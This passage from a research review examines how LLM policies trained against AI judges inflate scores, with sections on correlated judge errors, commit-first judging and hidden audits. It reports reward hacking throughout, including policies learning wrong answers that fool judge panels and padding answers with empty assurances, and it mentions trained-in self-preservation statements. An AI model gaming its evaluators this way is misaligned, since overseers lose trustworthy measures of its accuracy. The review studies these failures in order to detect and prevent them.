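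Users can also reduce the available evidence. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* that if a model serves one group badly, that group sends fewer queries, which leaves less data about it for the next model.

The analogy with games fails in several ways. Fudenberg and Levine assume that players eventually learn what happens in situations they meet often. A judge that learns from its own verdicts gets no such feedback, so it can be wrong even about the kinds of outputs it scores most often. They also assume that players don't manipulate how others learn, but a policy's outputs can distort the judge's next training set. A judge also generalizes, so training it on labels for long solutions may change its scores for short ones, for better or worse, without any evidence about short ones.

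### Retraining with outside labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what repeated retraining achieves when the labels are good. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the iterated version repeats the whole process. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a labeler chose the better one.
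2. A fresh reward model learned from the labeler's choices.
3. The policy trained against that reward model.

A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labeler. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the judges had 70 or 160 million.

After the first round, the labeler gave a negative score to a policy that moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distance. The gap between the judge's scores and the labeler's narrowed from round to round, but improvement slowed after about three rounds and a small gap remained. In every round, the judge's scores still began to diverge from the labeler's once the policy moved beyond the kind of outputs in the judge's training data. Each retraining seems to have extended the range in which the judge was reliable without removing its limits.

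Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the judge's training data. Using all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Using a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data, worked only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore probably came from having more data, up to 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, rather than from keeping examples of old outputs.

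The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Training with a better judge can't easily repair a policy that has already learned to exploit a worse judge, partly because such a policy produces less varied outputs to learn from. However, restarting also discards whatever the policy had learned well.

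In these results, retraining brought the judge's scores closer to the labeler's. The experiment treats the labeler's scores as the truth, so if the labeler had a blind spot, the judge would presumably have learned it.

### Training the judge and the policy together

Some systems train one model at the same time to produce outputs and to evaluate them. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried this with a 3-billion-parameter coding model. Unit tests supplied the reward, but the model also learned to pick the working program from a pair and to repair failed programs.

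Over six rounds, the pass rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%. On HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, accuracy went from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. After five rounds, the model's KL divergence from the original was about 34 times that of a model trained on the test results alone. The model also got no better at repairing programs, fixing 4 of 34 before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

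The drop on HumanEval was about four problems in a single run, which is weak evidence of harm. The reward also never came from the model's own verdicts, and learning to compare programs counted only a twentieth as much as learning to repair them. The study is therefore better evidence about the risks of sharing weights between tasks than about judges that confirm their own verdicts. Still, it shows that a rising training reward can be misleading even when it comes from running the code.

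### When the policy writes its own exercises

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play, in which one model alternates between writing tasks and solving them. The tasks were short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each would print. Pu and colleagues varied the solver's reward and whether a gate filtered the training data. The reward was based either on the program's real output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agreed. When switched on, the gate admitted a program to the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

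They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which a valid program always has exactly one answer. The ranges in the table cover different rewards for the task writer.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Real output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
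| Off | Agreement | Below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the gate, the Python training data filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so even the real output was unreliable. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Its reward approached the maximum within about 200 steps while its accuracy fell to almost zero. Rewarding the task writer according to real outputs sped up this collapse, perhaps because cleaner tasks made it easier for the solver's answers to agree.

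Pu and colleagues conclude too broadly that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward. Majority voting collapsed on Shafayat and colleagues' largest training set, even though its competition problems were sound and would have needed no such gate. Pu and colleagues used simpler tasks, and their gate runs every program, so the loop had an outside check on its questions even when it had none on its answers.

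Small leaks in the gate were hard to notice. When it let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on similar test tasks barely changed, at 67%. At a leak of 40%, accuracy on those test tasks fell to 0.4%, while an average over several kinds of coding task was still slightly above its starting level.

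A strict gate also has a drawback. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks entered the training data, and learning stalled. Letting in more faulty programs didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside.

### What exploration can and can't prevent

When the reward is agreement, it moves with the policy, because every change in the policy's answers changes which answers agree. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out where this process settles for a single question with n possible answers. They add exploration, a pull of strength c towards giving every answer the same probability, and find three possibilities:

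- If c is below 1/n, the policy almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start.
- If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it always ends up giving every answer equal probability.
- In between, the result depends on the starting point.

With ten possible answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. The states in which one answer leads and the rest are equal satisfy

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M),

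where M is the leading answer's probability. For c = 0.2, the solutions are about 24% and 76%. A leading answer that starts above 24% grows until it reaches 76%, and one that starts below 24% loses its lead. Exploration is therefore cheapest early, before one answer has pulled ahead.

None of this depends on which answer is correct. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in this model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so a wrong answer that starts ahead of the right one stays ahead. Such exploration only keeps the right answer available for a different judge to identify.

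In a test on 128 competition problems, chosen so that the most common answer was wrong for half of them, researchers gave a small Qwen model a bonus for rare answers during training.

| | Untrained | Agreement reward | Agreement reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Solved at least once in 32 tries | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a separate judge picks from 32 answers | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

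The bonus kept many more correct answers among the samples but eliminated most of the gain in average accuracy. When a separate judge chose the answer, the policy that had never trained on its own agreement performed best.

How developers add the bonus also matters. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus before GRPO rescaled the rewards, it prevented collapse, but a bonus of the same size added afterwards did not.

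### A bias that comes with quality

Honest outside labels can still teach a judge the wrong lesson, because a preference between two answers doesn't record the reason for it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to exploit this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI, whether or not AI was relevant, or a worse answer that didn't mention it.

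GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. Given two answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword "AI" 79.4% of the time. But in the policy's own answers, the keyword nearly always came with better quality. In 41.2% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer contained it, compared with 0.1% in which only the rejected answer did. The pattern was the same when humans ranked the answers, at 36.1% and 1.3%.

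The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's choices learned to favor the keyword "AI" itself, giving the higher score to the answer that contained it in 76.9% of pairs with similar content. Reinforcement learning against this judge raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%. The same method amplified other habits under best-of-N selection, including praising certain brands and expressing a wish for self-preservation.

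Replacing the judge didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues had four independent reward models select among the policy's answers. None of these models favored the keyword, but their selections still contained it more often as N increased, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. In a separate test, the biased preference data had a much smaller effect on two ordinary models, raising keyword use from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

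Iterated RLHF did not slow the keyword's spread in the second or third round, but it did in the fourth, and much more in the fifth. By then, most of the new pairs had the keyword in both answers. Such pairs gave no evidence for or against the keyword, but they diluted the earlier pairs that had favored it. Labelers never had the chance to reject the keyword in a good answer. Answer quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

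Hahm and colleagues built the link between quality and bias into the policy, and say it is an open question whether normal training produces one. Weaker links seem likely, for instance between quality and length. In a version of the experiment where biased answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 still raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33%.

### Keeping outside data and slowing the judge

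Retained outside data limit how far a loop can drift. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, cites a theorem about models trained partly on their own outputs. If a share α of the data in each round is real, the bound on the total drift after t rounds is proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)^t) / α.

With 10% real data, this can never exceed 10, no matter how many rounds are run. As the real share approaches zero, it approaches t, the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds it would be close to 100. The theorem applies to models that imitate their own data. It limits how far they drift but does not show that the starting point was right.

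In *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, Sarr (2026) tested both retained labels and slower judge updates. The test world had only 4,096 possible outputs, so he could calculate every policy's true quality exactly. When the judge updated after every policy update, true quality stopped improving almost at once while the judge's scores kept rising.

| Judge | Final true quality | Correlation of judge's ranking with true quality |
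|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated after every 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Same, plus a small set of true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Reset at intervals to its original state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Continuously corrected with true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

Slower updates helped, but the frozen judge, the slowest case, did no better than the fastest-updating one. The judge apparently needs to learn from new outputs, but not so quickly that it shifts with every change in the policy. Sarr reports the best of several settings for each remedy, which makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are. We also can't infer the right pace for a language model from a world this small.

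The theory supports slower updates for a narrower reason. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that when a model strongly affects its own data, collecting more data between updates leads to a stable model faster. That model can still have errors that its data don't test.

### Gates on updates

A gate lets a change through only if there is enough evidence that it helps. Ordinary statistical tests are a poor fit for a system that keeps proposing changes, because if each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. Sengupta's agent system uses tests that remain valid however often it checks the results, and all its changes share one error budget.

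In single runs on 52 software problems, the full system solved 28 instead of 24 with one model and 34 instead of 29 with another. The gate on edits to the agent's own instructions and tools was too slow to include, so these runs don't show whether it works.

A gate's usefulness also depends on where its evidence comes from. If the gate uses the judge's own scores, it can rule out lucky results but can't catch updates that exploit the judge's blind spots, because those updates really do raise the scores. The gate in Pu and colleagues' experiments was useful because it ran the programs.

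### Sampling what the judge dislikes

Exploration provides evidence that the other remedies don't. In the example of long and short solutions, the developers could use 50 of their 1,000 labels on short solutions. They would find about 45 correct where the judge predicted 20, and retraining could then correct the error. For the keyword bias, they could add pairs with similar content in which only one answer mentions AI, so that labelers can reject the mention directly.

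Both fixes require the developers to have some idea which outputs the judge has misjudged. Random exploration doesn't, but it can easily miss errors that show up only when several things change together. Fudenberg and Levine give an example in which an agency sets policy for two countries that compete for a foreign investor. When one country refuses to grant the investor a monopoly, the investor goes to the other, so refusing appears to be worth nothing, while granting a monopoly appears to be worth 3.3. If both refused, the investor would still invest, and each country's policy would be worth 4. If each country refuses independently 10% of the time, both refuse at once only 1% of the time, so the agency may wait a long time for evidence that refusing in both countries is better.

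## Can a second judge see what the first one misses?

A second judge can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one, and judges from different companies share many of their errors. A panel that rates the same finished answer therefore protects less than its size suggests, and a policy can learn to satisfy every member. A judge that works out its own answer first is much harder to fool, if it can solve the problem.

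### What three votes are worth

Suppose three judges each accept 40% of wrong answers, and a system returns an answer only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of wrong answers.

Now suppose that half of the wrong answers look convincing. Each judge accepts 70% of those and 10% of the rest, so it still accepts 40% of wrong answers overall. All three judges accept 34% of the convincing answers and almost none of the others, so the panel accepts 17% of all wrong answers. The judges don't influence one another, but their verdicts have a correlation of 0.375 because the same answers tend to fool them all.

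If a policy learns to make 90% of its wrong answers convincing, the panel accepts 31% of them, even though no judge has changed.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

One way to measure shared errors is to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the estimate is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This describes how much averaging reduces random variation in the panel's error rate. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

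*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, but even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

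In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
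|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than expected. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had almost the same error correlation (0.42) as three versions of Gemini (0.40). *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them.

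Accuracy also seems to matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for whether the models came from the same company.

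Hossain and colleagues found the lowest correlation between judges' errors, 0.07, when they paired a leading model with a small open one. But small models also make more mistakes, which can outweigh the benefit of making different ones. The mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, while a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

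A panel of judges beat its best member in *SynthAVE*, but in Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or beat the panel. Finding the best judge takes labeled data, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when nobody knows which judge to trust.

### Judges that favor their own students

A judge may have shaped a model without scoring any of its outputs. Developers often train a small model on text from a larger model, then use the larger model or a related one as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether such judges favor the models trained this way.

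GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small Mistral model on each set, and the three larger models then compared the answers of these student models. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in only 40%. GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the 50% average. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above average, the preference leakage score for the pair is 20%.

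The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% when they were the judges. It fell to 8.9% when other models from the same series judged instead, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with models from an older series. But GPT-4o and Llama showed no leakage, with a score of −0.1%.

The training method also mattered. When the larger models only chose between pairs of responses, and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the score was 5.2%. Students seem to pick up more of a judge's style by imitating its text than by learning from its preferences.

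The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, yet a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. No people rated the answers in the main experiment, so we can't tell from the score which judge was right. But it does show that a judge from outside the training loop can still be a poor independent check if the training data came from a related model.

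Judges can also favor their own model family without any such training. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranking eight medical answers placed those from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. That figure includes answers the judge itself wrote, so it may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

A judge from another family is usually still the better choice. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared the solutions of 12 models and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong reasoning models gained the most from cross-family checks. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second Qwen model raised a Qwen judge's accuracy from 66.5% to 74.0% when the prompt contained misleading appeals to authority. A second judge from another family did better against three of the four biases tested, but the best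 family depended on the bias.

### Wrong answers that fool judges from other companies

The measurements so far used answers that nobody had optimized against the judges. Zhou tested the harder case, using the Qwen policy that had learned to produce answers it scored highly while about 80% of them stayed wrong. Other judges, not used in its training, scored the policy's answers from before and after that training.

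| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the panel's best run. Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of wrong answers after training. In the best run it accepted only 64% of correct ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

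Given each judge's individual error rate, the panel would have accepted 24% of wrong answers before training and 47% afterwards if the three judges' errors had been independent. Correlated errors therefore explain much of the panel's weakness at the start. By the end, the larger problem was that each judge was accepting a larger share of wrong answers. The whole panel newly accepted 255 wrong answers, 117 of them to questions on which no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

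Zhou also used the panel in training, rewarding the policy only when all three judges accepted its answer. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy didn't improve. For a Qwen3 14B judge not used in this training, the share rose from 56% to 85%. However, that judge belongs to the same model family as the policy and one of the panel members, so it is a weak test of whether the errors would fool an unrelated judge.

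This policy was unusually inaccurate because Zhou had turned off its reasoning, but panels can also fail with a more capable policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school-level word problems. The reward depended on the probability a judge gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with an answer key. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had started to repeat its final answer and add empty assurances that this answer was the only logical conclusion.

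Averaging the verdicts of four judges from different families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. High initial accuracy therefore gives limited protection, because the gap between the judges' verdicts and the truth stays small only while that accuracy lasts.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

A panel can require unanimity, take a majority or give better judges more weight. Zhou proves that no such rule removes a blind spot that all the judges share, given three assumptions:

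- **Shared signal.** All the judges respond to one scale of plausibility, and none becomes less likely to accept a wrong answer as its plausibility rises.
- **No other connection.** At any given level of plausibility, the judges' errors are independent.
- **Monotone rule.** An extra vote to accept never makes the panel reject, and the panel accepts whenever every judge does.

As a wrong answer becomes more plausible, each judge is at least as likely to accept it as before. Extra acceptances can't count against the answer, so the panel is at least as likely to accept it too. If q₁(s) to qₙ(s) are the judges' chances of accepting a wrong answer with plausibility s, the panel's chance is at least

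q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s).

When every judge's chance of accepting an answer approaches 1, so does the panel's. A rule for combining their verdicts could avoid this only by sometimes rejecting an answer because more judges had accepted it, which would also penalize good answers.

Assuming that the judges err independently at each level of plausibility favors a unanimous panel, since any further correlation would make joint mistakes more common. The assumption that they share a signal is easier to dispute, because it fails if one judge runs the program or checks the sums. Making an answer more plausible doesn't change what that judge finds.

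The proof also doesn't show how high the panel's false-positive rate will go. In the earlier example, each judge accepts at most 70% of convincing wrong answers, so a unanimous panel never accepts more than 34%. One strict judge can keep the rate low, which may be why a stronger judge worked so much better than a weak one in rubric training. Zhou's conclusion that panels can't escape the problem is therefore too broad, although it fits the judges he tested.

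### Making the judge answer first

Telling a judge to check the work may not be enough. When Zhou instructed the Qwen judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. He then tried commit-first judging:

1. The judge reads the problem, with the policy's answer in view.
2. It writes down its own answer before making any comparison.
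3. It accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

The same model now accepted 1.2% of wrong answers in a test on 128 problems. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem gave similar results on the full set of 1,319 problems, where the judge also accepted 97% of correct answers. A Llama judge that had barely been able to tell right answers from wrong ones accepted only 3.5% of wrong answers when it had to commit to an answer first.

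Zhou also used the version with the hidden answer as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the method prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy barely changed.

Some of the benefit may come from extra reasoning. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems first had reasoning turned on and could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could use up to 256.

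### A limit on false positives, and a test for anchoring

A commit-first judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. If its answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − solve accuracy,

where solve accuracy is the share of problems that the judge gets right on its own, counting only those that the policy got wrong. The Qwen judge solved 93%, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The measured 1.2% is lower because the judge's mistakes usually differed from the policy's.

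The same limit can be used to test for anchoring, in which the displayed answer influences the judge's own solution. If a judge is supposed to solve problems independently but exceeds the limit, its verdicts aren't independent. The judge that Zhou told to check the work exceeded it by 65 percentage points. He calculates that at least 1.2 bits of information about the displayed answer must have reached the judge's solution. That figure assumes that the judge solved each problem and compared the answers, but it may have skipped the solving.

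The test can reveal anchoring but can't rule it out. A judge that solves half the problems could accept 40% of wrong answers and stay within its 50% limit, even if the displayed answer influenced every verdict.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

Commit-first judging depends on whether the judge can find the right answer itself, rather than on whether an answer looks right to it. Kim and colleagues show what happens when the judge can't, by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted mistakes that matched its own. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected correct answers it had missed.

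If a judge gets 20% of the questions the policy answered wrongly wrong too, and makes the same mistake as the policy in 60% of those cases, it accepts 12% of the policy's wrong answers. The two are more likely to make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions, so the method should work better on problems with many possible answers.

Zhou found that very weak judges got worse when they committed to their own solutions first. In his test with 16 programs per problem, doing so raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters but reduced it from 0.38 to 0.23 for one with 8 billion. A judge with 14 billion parameters did no better than the 8-billion-parameter judge, so a substantial gap remained.

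*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found the same dependence in programs that a search had optimized. On a task about merging intervals, an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another, but every accepted program failed hidden tests, and a commit-first judge accepted none. On a task where the judge's own answer was wrong, the search in one run converged on programs with exactly the judge's score. The paper suggests checking the judge beforehand by having it solve the tasks and scoring its solutions with hidden tests. This check is worth running even on a strong model, since a smaller judge solved one task that a leading model failed.

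A judge's own beliefs can also make it reject good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source material flagged errors in 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but in 54% when it also saw the question. The paper attributes the increase to the judge answering the question itself and then grading against its own answer.

Above all, the method works only when answers can match. Two good essays will differ in almost every sentence, and Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future research.

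### Why some ensembles do work

Tan and colleagues had more success with an ensemble because its members contribute answers instead of rating another model's. Two policies each write eight answers to a question, and all 16 count towards one vote. Suppose the first policy writes the wrong answer 12 five times and the right answer 15 twice, while the second writes 15 five times and never writes 12. A vote among the first policy's answers alone would reward 12, but the combined vote favors 15 by seven to five.

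The full method also gives partial credit to less common answers when the policies are unsure, and leaves out some answers when they disagree. At the end, it merges the two policies into one model. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best self-reward baseline and 38.9% for training with an answer key. The reported 6.2% improvement over the self-reward baseline is relative, and the absolute gain is 2.2 percentage points. Removing the ensemble hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method.

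If both policies make the same mistake, the vote still rewards it. When the combined majority was wrong, the average error in the training rewards was still about 0.5, down from 0.66 without the selection step. Even so, accuracy kept improving as the training data grew from 8,000 to about a million examples.

Ensembles of reward models, whose members all rate the same response, have had more mixed results. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles greatly reduced overoptimization when a larger model supplied the training labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preferences and found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles didn't prevent. An ensemble whose members start from the same pretrained model can reveal uncertainty caused by too few comparisons, but not errors that all the members inherited from that model.

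Much of the conflict between these results comes from whether panel members rate answers or solve the problem themselves. A wrong answer can fool a panel of raters just by looking right to them, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. If the members solve the problem, a wrong answer passes only when it matches one they reach themselves. Raters can still help when their errors differ enough, as they did in the mixed ensemble of translation metrics, though nobody had trained a policy against that ensemble. A judge that produces its own answers can still fail if training can change those answers, as happened when majority voting collapsed.

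For open-ended work, where there is no answer to match, human labels may be worth more than extra judges. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) compared its own reward models, trained on human ratings, with an ensemble of prompted judges. The reward models' scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings, and the ensemble's at 0.38.

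Giving the judge a few known answers can also prevent a collapse that extra judges can't. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable through a long training run that had collapsed without them. With correct answers to only 1%, accuracy declined slightly.

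## How can the loop be detected?

The most reliable way to detect a self-confirming loop is to check some of the steered outputs against true answers that weren't used in the steering. A few hundred such answers will reveal a large gap between the judge's scores and the truth. Without true answers, an evaluator has to rely on warning signs from other judges, the policy's own probabilities or the judge's reaction to planted errors. All of these can miss a blind spot, and some raise false alarms when the outputs have really improved.

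### Running a hidden audit

A hidden audit repeatedly tests the policy on questions whose answers neither the judge nor the training process can use. Zhou took his questions from a part of the dataset not used in training. For programming problems, he also automatically checked each judge prompt for leaked answers and chose recent problems that the policy was less likely to have seen. Memorized answers would raise accuracy and make the gap look smaller than on new questions.

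At each checkpoint, the evaluator records the judge's pass rate, the true accuracy and the false-positive rate. A change in the gap between pass rate and accuracy is more informative than the gap's size, because a judge may be lenient from the start without the policy learning to exploit it. Zhou also tracks discrimination, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For his Qwen judge, discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end the judge accepted wrong answers almost as often as correct ones.

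Multiplying the judge's false-positive rate by the policy's error rate, both taken from the same data, gives a risk score before training starts. For the Qwen policy this was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 0.51. The score ranked Zhou's settings roughly by how severe their inflation later became. It can't predict the outcome of a single run, since two of his five Gemma runs showed no inflation despite having the same starting point as the others.

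An audit can also give a reassuring result. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Their software checked every training answer against the answer key and logged the result, but did not use it in the reward. Across 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a run rewarded by the answer key itself.

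The researchers' company built the judge. The run also lasted only 100 steps, whereas majority voting took several hundred to collapse on its hardest training set, so this audit mainly rules out early hacking.

In another run, on problems that the model mostly failed, the same judge was overconfident. Its average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, which suggests that the policy wasn't learning to exploit the judge. An audit that mixed easy and hard problems could have missed the overconfidence, so it makes sense to report the gap between average reward and accuracy separately for hard problems.

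### How many questions an audit needs

If a policy is right with probability a, the 95% margin of error on its measured accuracy over n questions is about

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

At 20% accuracy, the margin of error is ±7 percentage points with 128 questions and ±2 with 1,319. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the margin.

The gap has its own margin. Let b be the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and c the share that are right but rejected. The gap is b − c, and its margin is

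1.96 × √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of all answers and wrongly rejects 5%. The gap is 5 points, with a margin of error of ±7 points on 128 questions and ±2 on 1,319, so the smaller audit couldn't distinguish the gap from zero. But Zhou's gap of 74 points would have been obvious from 20 questions.

These formulas account only for variation from the choice of questions. Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated one checkpoint twice on the same 500 problems, with four answers to each, and got 74.85% and 73.90%. A one-point drop between checkpoints may therefore be noise.

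### When the audit joins the loop

If developers choose a checkpoint by its audit score, that score will tend to be too high. Suppose a team saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 20%, and releases the one that does best on 128 audit questions. If the measurement errors are independent, the released checkpoint will score about 27% on average. With 1,319 questions, it will score about 22%. Real checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. But a team that also tunes prompts, rewards and training settings makes far more than 20 comparisons, which increases it.

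Pombal and colleagues note that benchmarks also lose value through repeated use, even when nobody deliberately optimizes for them. The simplest remedy is to keep two sets of questions, one for monitoring training and choosing when to stop, and another that the team opens only once, to measure the model it has chosen. For metric-based evaluations, Pombal and colleagues suggest a similar split, with some metrics available during development and others held back. They warn that this works only if the two groups of metrics don't share errors.

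### With only other judges

MINTADJUST, the correction that Pombal and colleagues propose for translation metrics, needs no human ratings. It estimates what the steering metric would have given a translation if it had taken no part in choosing it. With COMET as the steering metric, the method works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that used no metric, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
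2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. Pombal and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many small decision trees.
3. Score the steered translations with the other metrics, and use the trained model to predict their COMET scores.

An evaluator can predict each system's COMET score from other metrics and rank systems by the predictions. To look for a loop, the evaluator can also subtract the prediction from the actual score and treat any excess as suspect. If the other metrics predict 84 and COMET gives 87, the 3 extra points may come from the loop, or they may reflect a real improvement that the other metrics can't measure.

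Pombal and colleagues tested the method on the 2024 WMT competition. One system in the competition used COMET to choose its translations, and it came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. The table shows how closely each method agreed with human raters when comparing this system with its rivals. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, both on which system was better and on how certain the result was.

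| Ranking method | All rivals | Strong rivals only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

MINTADJUST did best on 5 of the 11 language pairs, but across all rivals it was no better than the compromised metric it was meant to correct. It had a small lead when the rivals were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For English to Ukrainian, it scored 0.72, below COMET's 0.81. Switching to MetricX or XCOMET would not have helped either.

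The method's main weakness is that steering also distorts related metrics. Suppose a blind spot adds 3 points to the COMET score and raises the other metrics enough to add 2 points to the prediction. The excess is then only 1 point, and if all the metrics fully share the blind spot, there is no excess. Using only word-matching metrics, which share fewer of COMET's errors, lowered agreement with human raters to 0.60–0.65 because those metrics measure quality poorly. Using only metrics that compare with a human reference raised it to 0.85–0.87. But Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same competition data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

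### With only the policy

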